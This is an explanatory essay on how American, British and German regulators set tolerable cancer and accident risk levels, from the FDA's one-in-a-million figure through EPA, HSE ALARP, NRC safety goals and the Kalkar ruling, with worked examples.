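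The final rule of February 1977 raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. Rodricks credits the figure to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel, who proposed it after long discussions with the agency's scientists. An unsigned set of research notes, *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, quotes the FDA's defense of the change in its revised proposal of 1979. Many commenters had objected that 1 in 100 million was needlessly strict, and the FDA agreed that it was too limiting for the public health benefit it provided. The agency wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase cancer risk, because Congress had meant to permit these drugs. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA found it "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and chose 1 in 1 million, the stricter level.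 The final regulation of 1987 kept that level.

The effect of this change on permitted doses depends on the curve used to estimate risk at low doses, which the FDA also replaced. Mantel and Bryan had used a probit model, in which each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation further down the tail of a bell curve. If a chemical gives tumours to 10 percent of animals at some dose, their curve puts the dose for a risk of 1 in a million about 3,000 times lower, and the dose for 1 in 100 million about 21,000 times lower. By the end of the decade the FDA had switched to a straight line, because researchers had shown that the older curve could understate low-dose risks. On a straight line, risk falls in proportion to dose, so a risk of 1 in a million requires a dose 100,000 times lower. The "safe" dose for this chemical at 1 in a million was therefore about five times lower than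 the original one at 1 in 100 million, even though the permitted risk was 100 times higher.

### How a cancer risk estimate is built

The EPA also settled on straight-line extrapolation in the 1970s. To see how it works, suppose that rats develop tumours in an extra 10 percent of cases at a dose of about 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. (Assessors use the lower end of the statistical range for that dose, which makes the chemical look more potent.) A straight line from that point down to zero has a slope of

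0.10 ÷ 5 = 0.02 per milligram per kilogram a day.

The assessor then estimates the dose of the most exposed person. Say a household drinks from a contaminated well with 10 micrograms of the chemical per litre. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres a day takes in 20 micrograms, or about 0.00029 milligrams per kilogram. The added lifetime risk is

0.00029 × 0.02 ≈ 6 / 1,000,000.

The owner would have to cut the concentration to about 1.75 micrograms per litre to bring the risk down to one in a million. A real assessment would also adjust for the difference in body size between rats and people, which would make the estimated risk roughly four times higher.

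Nobody could check the one-in-a-million dose by experiment. Rodricks notes that the animal data typically show risks no smaller than about 1 in 10, and a laboratory would need around a million rats to expect one extra tumour at that dose. In the 1970s statisticians proposed several curves that fitted the observed tumours equally well but predicted very different risks at low doses. Opponents used the disagreement to cast doubt on the whole method.

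### Does the figure have a scientific basis?

Kelly, a toxicology consultant, asked federal and state agencies, two former heads of the EPA, environmental groups and others where one in a million came from. None of the agencies could cite a source. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed it "sounded like such a nice phrase". Kelly concluded that the figure was arbitrary, that almost nobody had debated it, and that the country was spending billions of dollars to meet it at hazardous waste sites.

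Kelly also argues that other agencies misunderstood the FDA's standard. On this account, the FDA meant one in a million as a level of "essentially zero" risk, below which it need not look any further, and the other agencies mistook it for the highest risk they could accept.

Kelly is right that the number did not come from science. Mantel chose it for illustration, the FDA called its first version arbitrary, and Rodricks agrees that the level was a policy choice. But the same is true of every such figure, including the level of about 1 in 10,000 that agencies accept in practice, according to a survey of 132 federal decisions that Kelly cites. Toxicologists can estimate the risk from a dose, but they cannot determine how much risk people should accept.

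The claim about debate is weaker. Kelly counts only two comments on the FDA's proposal, but the FDA recalled many, and it had published its reasons by 1979. The speed-limit comparison doesn't quite fit the FDA's rule either. A drug could qualify for sale only if its residues stayed below the one-in-a-million level, so the figure worked as a limit for manufacturers from the start.

The strongest part of the critique is its objection to the figure's spread from cattle drugs to waste sites. Refusing a new cattle drug costs relatively little if farmers have others. At a waste site the poison is already in the ground, and removing the last traces can cost millions of dollars. Meeting a risk level that is reasonable for the drug may be a poor use of money at the site.

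### The Superfund range

By the time Kelly wrote, the EPA had adopted a risk range for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Its 1986 manual set a target cancer risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The National Contingency Plan of 1990, the programme's governing regulation, narrowed this to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Under the plan, officials start at one in a million, the "point of departure", and may settle on a higher risk if conditions at the site justify it. Kelly quotes an EPA lawyer who helped draft the plan and defended the range by arguing that a single strict number would have left fewer clean-up methods to choose from.

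The EPA uses the two ends of the range differently. In a 1991 memorandum, it told its staff that a site generally needs no action if its total cancer risk is below 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. A site at 50 in a million will therefore usually be left as it is, but one at 500 in a million will usually need a clean-up, and planning for that starts from a target of one in a million. If the clean-up meets the target, the remaining risk there will be one-fiftieth of the risk at the first site.

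### Acceptable risk and the ample margin of safety

For air pollution, the EPA's method came out of a lawsuit over vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make PVC plastic. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required limits on hazardous pollutants that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Since no level of vinyl chloride was known to be safe, the EPA feared that a literal reading of the law would require zero emissions and shut down whole industries. It instead set the limit at what the best available technology could achieve. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the law did not allow the agency to weigh cost and feasibility in this way.

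The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987). Judge Robert Bork, writing for the full court, relied on the Benzene case for the point that "safe" does not mean risk-free. The EPA did not have to demand zero emissions, but it had to decide, on health grounds alone, what level of risk was acceptable "in the world in which we live". It could consider cost and technology only afterward, when choosing how much further to cut emissions to provide the ample margin of safety.

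The EPA put numbers on these two steps in its 1989 rule for benzene emissions. In the first step, it presumes that a risk of up to about 100 in a million is acceptable for a person who breathes the highest concentration near a plant for 70 years. Officials can depart from that presumption after considering how many people are exposed, how many cancers they expect and how good the evidence is. In the second step, the agency tries to reduce the risk to one in a million or below for as many people as possible, taking cost into account.

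Suppose the most exposed neighbour of a plant faces a risk of 300 in a million. The EPA will normally require the owner to reduce this to about 100 in a million, whatever the cost. If a further filter would reduce it to 20, the agency can decide whether to require the filter based on its cost and how many people it would protect.

Congress wrote one in a million into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Under section 112(f)(2), the EPA must review the remaining risk from an industry within eight years of setting technology-based standards for it, and must issue further standards if the most exposed person still faces a cancer risk of one in a million or more. The same section preserves the approach of the benzene rule, which accepts risks up to a hundred times higher.

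The D.C. Circuit had to reconcile the two in 2008, in another case named *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. The EPA had reviewed a group of chemical plants, found a maximum risk of about 100 in a million, and left its standards unchanged. The NRDC argued that the agency had to bring the risk below one in a million. The court disagreed, because the section requires the EPA to issue standards but does not require those standards to reach one in a million. The EPA must consider further action when the risk is above that figure, but the figure is a goal rather than a limit. The agency could therefore take no further action on the hazardous waste burners, whose maximum risk was 9 in a million.

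### How other agencies' figures compare

| Agency and subject | Added cancer risk | Exposure | What the figure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, animal drugs | 1 in a million | Lifetime | Below it, a residue counts as "no residue" |
| EPA, air pollutants | 1 in a million | 70 years | Triggers further standards and serves as a goal |
| EPA, air pollutants | About 1 in 10,000 | 70 years | Presumptive limit for the most exposed person |
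| California, consumer and workplace warnings | 1 in 100,000 | 70 years | Above it, a business must warn people |
| OSHA, workplaces | 1 in 1,000 | 45 years of work | Benchmark for a significant risk |

OSHA's figure is ten times the EPA's presumptive limit, and the gap is wider per year of exposure, at about 22 in a million compared with 1.4 in a million. OSHA may begin to regulate at that level, but it does not have to reduce the risk below it. Its standards must be feasible for industry, so a large risk can remain. When OSHA tightened its limit for hexavalent chromium, a carcinogenic metal compound, in 2006, it estimated that exposure at the new limit over a working life would still cause 10 to 45 lung cancers per 1,000 workers.

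California's figure comes from Proposition 65, a ballot measure that voters passed in 1986. A business that exposes people to a listed carcinogen must warn them unless it can show that the risk is no more than 1 in 100,000. Because the law requires only a warning above that level, California can apply the figure to thousands of ordinary products without taking them off the market.

### Ethylene oxide

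Ethylene oxide is a gas that sterilises medical equipment that heat or moisture would damage. It also causes cancer. The EPA counts 89 commercial plants that use it (Federal Register, 2026). The agency set its first standards for them in 1994 and completed the required risk review in 2006, when it found that the standards already gave an ample margin of safety.

That finding relied on a potency estimate from California, under which a lifetime of breathing one microgram per cubic metre adds a cancer risk of 88 in a million. In 2016 the EPA finished a new assessment, based largely on a study of about 18,000 workers at sterilising plants. It put the risk from the same exposure at about 5,000 in a million, nearly 60 times higher. Consider someone whose air contains 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre:

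- on the older estimate, 0.02 × 88 ≈ 1.8 in a million
- on the 2016 estimate, 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 in a million

The air is the same, but the risk moves from close to the EPA's goal to the edge of what it presumes acceptable.

The agency therefore did a second risk review. In its 2023 proposal, it estimated the highest lifetime risk near a sterilising plant at about 6,000 in a million, 60 times the presumptive limit and above even OSHA's benchmark for workers. The final rule of April 2024 aimed to lower that risk to about 100 in a million. Plants using at least 30 tons of the gas a year had to remove 99.99 percent of it from the vents of their sterilising chambers. If all 30 tons went through those vents, about six pounds a year would escape. The rule also covered leaks into room air for the first time and required continuous monitoring, except at plants using less than 100 pounds a year, where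 the EPA judged the risk acceptable even without controls. The EPA expected total emissions to fall by 90 percent (Vargas, 2026, *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers*).

In March 2026, after the change of administration, the EPA proposed to rescind all the risk-based standards, arguing mainly that it had never had the power to issue them. Section 112 requires a technology review at least every eight years but mentions only one risk review, which has a deadline. The EPA infers that Congress wanted only one, and says that repeating it at will would leave industry without any certainty. In 2024 the agency had reasoned that nothing in the law forbids a second review.

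The contrast between the two kinds of review gives the EPA's position some support, but a deadline for doing something once does not normally prevent an agency from doing it again. Another part of the Act sets procedures for the "promulgation or revision" of these same risk standards, which suggests that Congress expected revisions. The EPA replies that this refers to revisions forced by a court or by a formal petition for reconsideration. Its past statements are also awkward for its position. In 2006 it declined commenters' request to allow for future changes, such as new houses near a plant, partly because it could revisit any rule if sufficient evidence appeared. It now says that it was referring generally to its technology reviews.

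Vargas points out that under the new reading, the EPA could not choose to repeat a completed risk review for this gas or any other hazardous air pollutant, even if later research showed the substance to be far more dangerous. The agency could still take the danger into account in technology reviews, for example by accepting a higher cost per ton for a potent carcinogen. But the EPA considers cost from the start of a technology review, so the industry would no longer face a health limit that applies regardless of cost.

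The EPA's second argument is that the 2016 estimate is too uncertain to support the standards. It notes that another plausible curve could have halved the estimated potency, and that using the central estimate instead of the statistical upper limit could have cut it to a third. It says the two changes together could lower the potency up to fivefold. But even a fivefold reduction would leave the potency at about 12 times the value used in 2006, and the maximum risk at 1,200 in a million instead of 6,000. These two uncertainties alone are therefore not enough to justify the earlier conclusion that the old standards were adequate.

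Texas regulators have published a far lower estimate of ethylene oxide's potency, and chemical companies went to court to argue that the EPA should have used it in a rule for chemical plants. The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's choice of its 2016 value in *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA* (2024). The agency can still change that value, but it would have to explain why. So far it has pointed to two worker studies published in 2025 and to uncertainty about how much ethylene oxide the human body makes naturally. The EPA says it is "plausible" that new information could change its view of the potency, but it has asked the public for evidence instead of proposing a replacement value.

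The EPA estimates that its proposals together would add 7.8 tons of emissions a year compared with the 2024 rule. Vargas notes that the agency calculated the savings for industry but, citing limits in methods and data, did not calculate the effect on health.

In late April 2026 the proposal was open for comment until 1 May. The 2024 standards were still law, though many had yet to take effect, and lawsuits against them by the industry and by environmental groups were on hold. In July 2025 President Trump had given a list of plants two extra years to comply. Until their new deadlines, those plants need only meet the standards that applied before 2024.

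## How do nuclear and industrial safety regulators decide what risk is tolerable?

British safety regulators set a ceiling on risk and weigh costs only below it, as the EPA does with air pollution. They sort risks into three bands. They normally forbid a risk in the top band, whatever its benefits. An employer may run a risk in the middle band once it has been reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Regulators do not usually require further action on risks in the bottom band, which they call "broadly acceptable".

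### The duty behind the bands

The ALARP duty comes from mining law. *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. His employer argued that shoring up its roads would have cost too much, but it lost. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

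Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still tells its inspectors that this is the key case. It adds that a firm's ability to pay is irrelevant, so a struggling company must take the same precautions for its workers as a rich one.

Neither the judges nor the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 put a number on tolerable risk; the numbers came from nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could comment. Until then, many experts had regarded the subject as too difficult for the public. HSE published its response in 1988 and revised it after a second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) defines tolerating a risk as living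 with it for the sake of a benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people take "pretty well as it is".

### Where the British limits come from

For workers, HSE set the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. It had looked at dangerous trades and found that this was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced higher risks.

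For members of the public living near a plant, HSE divided the workers' limit by ten to get a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. It didn't derive the factor of ten from anything, but observed that the result "as it happens" matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

The bottom band begins at 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE reasoned that a risk this small adds very little to the ordinary risks of life and does not make people change their behaviour. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 HSE document that extended the bands to all hazards, compares it with a total yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime, which is about 10,000 times as high.

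All three figures are based on risks people already tolerate. That is a better basis than the EPA had for its one in a million, but it only weakly supports the public limit. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from the journey, while someone living beside a chemical works may get nothing from it. HSE acknowledged that people demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it on them, but its only allowance for this is the factor of ten.

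The upper limits seldom determine whether a risk is tolerated, and HSE concedes that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Public alarm about a hazard, or a separate limit on accidents that kill many people at once, usually restricts the hazard before the upper limits do. For new nuclear stations, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public, because the Hinkley Point inquiry had proposed it and new designs could broadly meet it.

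The one-in-a-million level is closest to a true cutoff in land-use planning. When a developer wants to build houses near a chemical plant, HSE generally advises against it if residents would face a yearly risk above 10 in a million, and raises no safety objection if the risk is below 1 in a million. The upper figure is ten times stricter than the limit for people already living near a plant, because refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little.

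### An ALARP calculation

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion over the plant's life is 1 in 4,000. HSE values each prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices and each injury at a smaller sum, which puts the total harm at about £37.1 million. The expected benefit of eliminating the risk is therefore

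£37,100,000 × (1 / 4,000) ≈ £9,300.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would stop there. Because the law excuses only a gross disproportion, HSE multiplies the benefit by a factor that rises with the risk and the scale of the possible accident. It thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to

£9,300 × 10 = £93,000.

If a £60,000 valve would remove the risk, the company would have to fit it, even though the valve costs more than six times its expected benefit. It could refuse to build a £200,000 blast wall. The courts have never fixed the ratio of cost to benefit at which a company may refuse a measure, and HSE has no formula for it. A company cannot use such a calculation to justify an intolerable risk. It also cannot use one to avoid established good practice, unless its alternative is at least as effective.

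Now suppose the explosion is a hundred times less likely, at 1 in 10 million a year. Nobody's risk of dying in it can exceed that figure, so the risk falls well inside the bottom band. The expected benefit of removing the risk drops to £93. If a £50 repair would remove it, the repair is still reasonably practicable, and the company must make it.

HSE once described the bottom band differently. In 1992 it wrote that below one in a million it would not be reasonable to consider improvements that cost money, which reads like an exemption. By 2001 it said that regulators would not usually require further action, but that employers must still reduce risks wherever reasonably practicable. The later version better fits the 1974 Act, whose general duty has no exemption for small risks. HSE also enforces the law in this band. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk of death from gas was about 1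 in 1.5 million, yet HSE took action against landlords who skipped safety checks on gas heaters.

HSE also filters hazards at an earlier stage, by not expecting employers to consider those that are not a "reasonably foreseeable" cause of harm. On Adler's definition, this is a de minimis test stated in words rather than numbers. But for a foreseeable yet unlikely event, such as an earthquake, HSE says the need to consider it depends on how bad the consequences would be.

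The multiplier is now under political pressure. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a panel appointed by the British government, argued in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that ministers, not regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. It blamed the "erosion of the ALARP principle" for steadily rising costs. It wanted the legal test to be whether a measure is proportionate instead of whether it is grossly disproportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that a judge in *Baker v. Quantum*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011, had already called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute.

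The government backed all 47 of the panel's recommendations on 13 March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and that it asked an expert panel to review how the nuclear industry applies the three bands. If a new definition cut the factor in the chemical plant example from 10 to 1, the most the company would have to spend would fall from £93,000 to £9,300.

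### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up a similar question after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In its policy statement on safety goals of August 1986, it decided that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of its neighbours, and defined this as at most 0.1 percent of the risk they already faced. The NRC took the yearly risk of accidental death in the United States to be about 5 in 10,000, so the goal for prompt death in a reactor accident is

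0.001 × (5 / 10,000) = 1 / 2,000,000 a year.

This goal applies to the average person within a mile of the site boundary. For cancer, the background rate was about 2 deaths per 1,000 people a year, and 0.1 percent of that gives a goal of 1 in 500,000 a year for people within ten miles. The Commission chose 0.1 percent because it expected people to have no special concern about living near a plant at that level of risk.

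A safety goal tied to background risk rises and falls with that risk. By 2022 the American accidental death rate had risen above 6 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses, so the policy, read literally, would now permit somewhat more dangerous reactors.

To test a plant against the health goals directly, analysts have to model the weather, the spread of radioactive material and the evacuation. In practice the NRC's staff use two simpler measures. The reactor core should suffer severe damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity, early enough to catch people before they evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. NRC staff checked the second figure using a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, in which a neighbour's chance of prompt death after such a release was about 3 percent. The yearly risk is then

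(1 / 100,000) × 0.03 = 3 / 10,000,000,

which is below the goal of 5 in 10 million.

The core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to a single reactor, so a country with 100 reactors at that level could expect a damaged core about once a century. Most of these accidents would not kill anyone nearby if the containment building held, as it largely did at Three Mile Island.

Estimates of frequencies this low also depend on models, which leave out some factors. In 1988 HSE estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern British reactor at about 1 in a million a year. It then allowed for human error and other factors that it could not calculate, and judged that the true figure lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

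The NRC mainly uses the safety goals to decide whether new requirements are worthwhile and whether operators may change their plants. The goals are not legal limits, and a plant that misses one does not automatically lose its licence. Under guidance introduced in 1998, the NRC will normally consider a change that raises the core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million a year without requiring a calculation of the plant's total frequency. It examines larger increases more closely. This threshold is closer to a de minimis rule than the safety goals are, but it covers only small additions to a risk that the NRC already regulates.

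### Below regulatory concern

The NRC also tried to set a general lower limit for routine exposure to radiation. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had made the case for one in the 1980s. Everyone receives radiation from rocks and outer space, and its effects, if any, have been too small to prevent the human race from surviving. Weinberg argued in *Science and Its Limits* that an extra dose that is small by comparison should be acceptable, partly because nobody could ever detect its effect. He conceded that any particular level would be "somewhat arbitrary". His argument also does not distinguish undetectable harm from no harm, since a few extra cancers among millions of people could occur without anyone being able to detect them.

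In July 1990 the NRC announced a policy for practices "below regulatory concern". It would let companies dispose of slightly radioactive waste as ordinary rubbish, sell certain consumer products and release old sites without further control. The average exposed person could receive up to 0.1 millisieverts a year from each practice, or, as an interim measure, 0.01 millisieverts if the practice was widespread. The sievert measures radiation dose, weighted for harm, and people typically receive 2 or 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. The policy capped the total dose to everyone exposed at 10 sieverts a year.

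In the early 1990s regulators estimated that each millisievert carried a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 20,000. A dose of 0.1 millisieverts a year therefore carried a risk of 5 in a million each year, or 350 in a million over 70 years. That is three and a half times the lifetime risk that the EPA presumed acceptable for air pollutants. The cap on the total dose allowed about one death every two years from each practice.

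Environmental groups, several states and members of Congress objected, especially to allowing radioactive waste in ordinary landfills. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress revoked it and an earlier policy on exempting waste, and allowed states to regulate waste that the NRC exempted. The agency went back to granting exemptions for particular products and materials.

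Other countries kept a general exemption level. In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency reasoned that a yearly dose of some tens of microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert) is trivial. Because one person might be exposed to several exempt sources, they recommended an exemption level of about 10 microsieverts a year for each source. The IAEA's safety standards and European Union law still use that figure. At a risk of 1 in 20,000 per millisievert, that dose carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million.

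The abandoned American policy used the same level for widespread practices and a level ten times higher for all others. The international standards also let a source qualify for exemption even if an unlikely accident could give someone a dose of up to 1 millisievert.

### Radiation rules since May 2025

The NRC has long required companies to keep doses below its limits and "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This duty resembles ALARP and rests on the linear no-threshold model, which the EPA also uses for many carcinogens. The model assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, all the way to zero. Every reduction in dose would then bring some benefit, so there is always a reason to ask whether a further cut is worth its cost.

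In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the model. Supporters of the petitions argued that low doses are good for people, but the NRC found no compelling evidence for this. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and those of certain contractors, has since removed ALARA from its rules, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

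The NRC published its own proposal on 15 July 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it potentially the most significant revision of the radiation standards since 1991. The NRC largely kept its old position on the science. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so a few more deaths from very low doses are extremely hard to detect. The agency acknowledged that cells can repair some damage, so the true risk at those doses may be lower than the linear model implies, or even zero. But it found no agreed threshold and no alternative model ready for use. According to a 2020 analysis it cited, any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers. The NRC therefore rejected a rule that any dose below the limit needs no precautions.

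The NRC would nonetheless delete ALARA from its regulations. Companies would instead have to take progressively stronger measures as doses passed fixed levels below the limits. The agency argues that inspectors and companies have come to overlook the word "reasonably" and treat any available reduction as compulsory. As evidence, it says companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose and generally spend well above the value it recommends.

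The agency estimates that the whole package would save industry about $9.5 million a year, although it could not quantify every effect. That is a small sum across all the country's reactors, hospitals and other licensed users, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA has imposed great economic costs. The savings may be small because existing radiation programmes would satisfy the new rules, so many companies would have little reason to change them.

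Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, object that the NRC confirmed the science behind ALARA while discarding the principle. But the NRC could accept the science and still decide that some risks are too small to reduce further, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other.

However, the limits were not designed to correspond to such risks. The NRC allows a worker 50 millisieverts a year. At 1 in 20,000 per millisievert, the yearly risk is about 1 in 400, two and a half times the level that HSE considers barely tolerable. Since the early 1990s, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent advisory body, has recommended an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year, which comes to almost exactly 1 in 1,000. The NRC declined to adopt this recommendation.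 In 1991 it defended its own limit by comparing radiation workers' risk of death with that of workers in other industries, but the comparison seems to hold only if most workers receive far less than the limit, as they do now.

The NRC expects the remaining rules and industry habits to keep doses low if the radiation safety rule is eliminated, according to the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). That may well be right for existing plants, whose programmes already work to keep doses low. The effect is harder to predict for companies now designing new reactors, which would start without the rule. The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and in October the change was still a proposal, with final rules expected in November.

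## What did Germany's constitutional court decide about residual risk?

British and American regulators express the nuclear risks they tolerate as numbers. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, decided *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) without such a number. The case concerned a fast breeder reactor, which can produce more plutonium fuel than it burns, at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The authorities granted the first building permit in December 1972, and a farmer whose land lay within a mile of the site sued to overturn it.

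Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the authorities to license a reactor only if the operator takes every necessary precaution against damage "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The higher administrative court in Münster thought this was an insufficient basis for approving breeder reactors, given what large-scale use of plutonium could mean for safety and civil liberties. According to a summary of its decision, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the court thought the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy required parliament to decide explicitly whether to allow them. It referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

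The Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, but held that parliament had done so by passing the Act, which also covers breeders. Kalkar was a prototype, and no decision on using breeders commercially was due before the 1990s. If later developments undermined the original decision, the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider it. The Deutscher Bundestag (1978), the federal parliament, debated the reactor again that December, along with a motion for a commission of inquiry. The builders finished the reactor, but it never went into operation, and the project ended in 1991 after costing about 7 billion marks.

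### The standard of practical reason

The court also had to consider how safe a reactor must be. Article 2 of the German constitution protects life and physical integrity. Since the 1970s the court had read it as both limiting what the state may do to people and requiring the state to protect them from harm by others, including a company that runs a reactor.

The court reasoned that this duty does not require absolute certainty, because such a demand would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out nearly every licence for the use of technology. No engineer can prove that a pressure vessel, a dam or an airliner will never fail. The court therefore accepted estimates based on "practical reason", a standard it took from the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer. The authorities may license a reactor only if damage is "practically excluded" according to the current state of science and technology.

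Nobody can escape the uncertainty that remains beyond that point, so all citizens must bear it as part of living in society. German lawyers call this residual risk. Ernst Benda, then the court's president, discussed the passage in a lecture printed in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981). He concluded that people have no fundamental right to a life without risk, but can demand that the state minimise it.

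The argument shows why the permitted risk cannot be zero, but it is less help in deciding who should bear the remaining risk. A farmer next to a reactor bears more of the risk than someone 300 kilometres away, although both may use its electricity. Benda saw a related problem with nuclear waste, which will expose later generations to risk. He thought the state could not entirely neglect this residual risk.

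### Danger, precaution and residual risk

Lawyers read the judgment as distinguishing three categories. A *danger* is a situation that is likely enough to end in harm if nobody intervenes, and the state must avert it. The required likelihood is lower when the potential harm is greater, so the police may act on an anonymous bomb threat even if an explosion is only a remote possibility. A *risk* is a situation in which harm is less likely or more uncertain, and it calls for precaution. Analysts can't judge these from everyday experience, so they have to extrapolate from tests and models. *Residual risk* lies beyond the threshold of practical reason, and nobody has to take measures against it.

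Under the rule that Breuer and Marburger (1981) attached to these zones in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, operators would have to avert dangers whatever the cost, but take precautions against mere risks only where the precautions were technically feasible and economically reasonable. Benda thought this rule constitutionally defensible, provided that cost did not decide whether science called for a precaution.

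The German scheme resembles the three British bands, except in the lowest band. A British employer must still make a £50 repair that removes a tiny risk if the repair is worth the money, whereas a German operator has no further duty once a risk counts as residual. This makes the German category much closer to a true exemption.

Above that line, German law can be stricter than the British duty. In 1972 the Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, held that if a precaution is scientifically necessary but not yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the licence. The Constitutional Court adopted this rule in *Kalkar*. The rule fits poorly with Breuer and Marburger's condition that precautions be feasible.

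Fritz Ossenbühl, a law professor who spoke in the same lecture series as Benda, doubted that anyone could say where danger ends and risk begins. He preferred a single concept of danger, in which the required probability falls as the possible harm grows.

### Why the court set no number

German safety laws use three phrases for increasingly strict standards. "Generally recognised technical rules" are those most practitioners accept. The "state of the art" includes newer solutions that are not yet generally accepted. The Atomic Energy Act uses the strictest phrase, the "state of science and technology", so the required protection rises as researchers learn more.

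The Bundesverfassungsgericht argued that this vagueness was protective. If parliament wrote a fixed safety level into the Act, operators could do no more than meet it, even after scientists discovered a new hazard or engineers found a better safeguard. The court called rigid rules a "regression at the expense of safety". It also thought the executive was better placed than parliament to keep adjusting the requirements.

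Dieter Smidt, who directed the institute for reactor development at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, offered a less flattering explanation in the 1981 lectures. Engineers could now estimate the probability of a reactor accident, which raised the question of what probability the law would accept. Smidt quoted a Bavarian jurist's remark that parliament would then have to condemn so many people to death with a probability of 1 in 100,000. He likened avoiding the question to an ostrich hiding its head. Regulators had already answered it implicitly when they listed the accidents that a plant must withstand and treated anything worse as too unlikely to matter.

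A flexible standard could still contain a numerical limit, though no one number runs through the case law. For routine emissions from nuclear plants, a government ordinance capped the dose to the public at 0.3 millisieverts a year. In 1980, in a case about the Stade reactor, the Federal Administrative Court held that the risk below such limits was residual. It reasoned that the risk was smaller than that from natural radiation and several orders of magnitude below other risks of modern life. At the risk per millisievert that regulators used by the early 1990s, the full dose comes to

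0.3 × (1 / 20,000) = 1.5 / 100,000 a year,

or about 1 in 67,000. Around 15,000 people a year were then dying on West German roads, roughly 1 in 4,000 of the population. The risk at the limit was therefore only about 16 times smaller than the risk of dying in traffic. Scientists' estimates in 1980 were lower, and most neighbours would have received far less than the full dose, but the comparison was weaker than the court made it sound.

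### From Wyhl to Brunsbüttel

Before *Kalkar*, two administrative courts had disagreed about how to guard against a reactor's pressure vessel bursting without warning, which could cause a national catastrophe. Experts put the chance of a burst at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. In 1977 the court in Freiburg ruled that the builders of a plant at Wyhl had to exclude such an accident absolutely, by putting a reinforced concrete shield around the vessel. The court in Würzburg, ruling on the Grafenrheinfeld plant, accepted better steel and repeated inspections instead, because a burst was unlikely by human judgement.

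The Freiburg ruling is hard to reconcile with *Kalkar*, since it demanded the certainty that the Constitutional Court later said nobody could provide. The shield might also have increased the danger by preventing inspectors from examining the vessel from outside. But the risk of a burst was not obviously negligible. If the chance is 1 in a million per reactor per year, the chance of at least one burst among 20 reactors running for 40 years is about 1 in 1,250.

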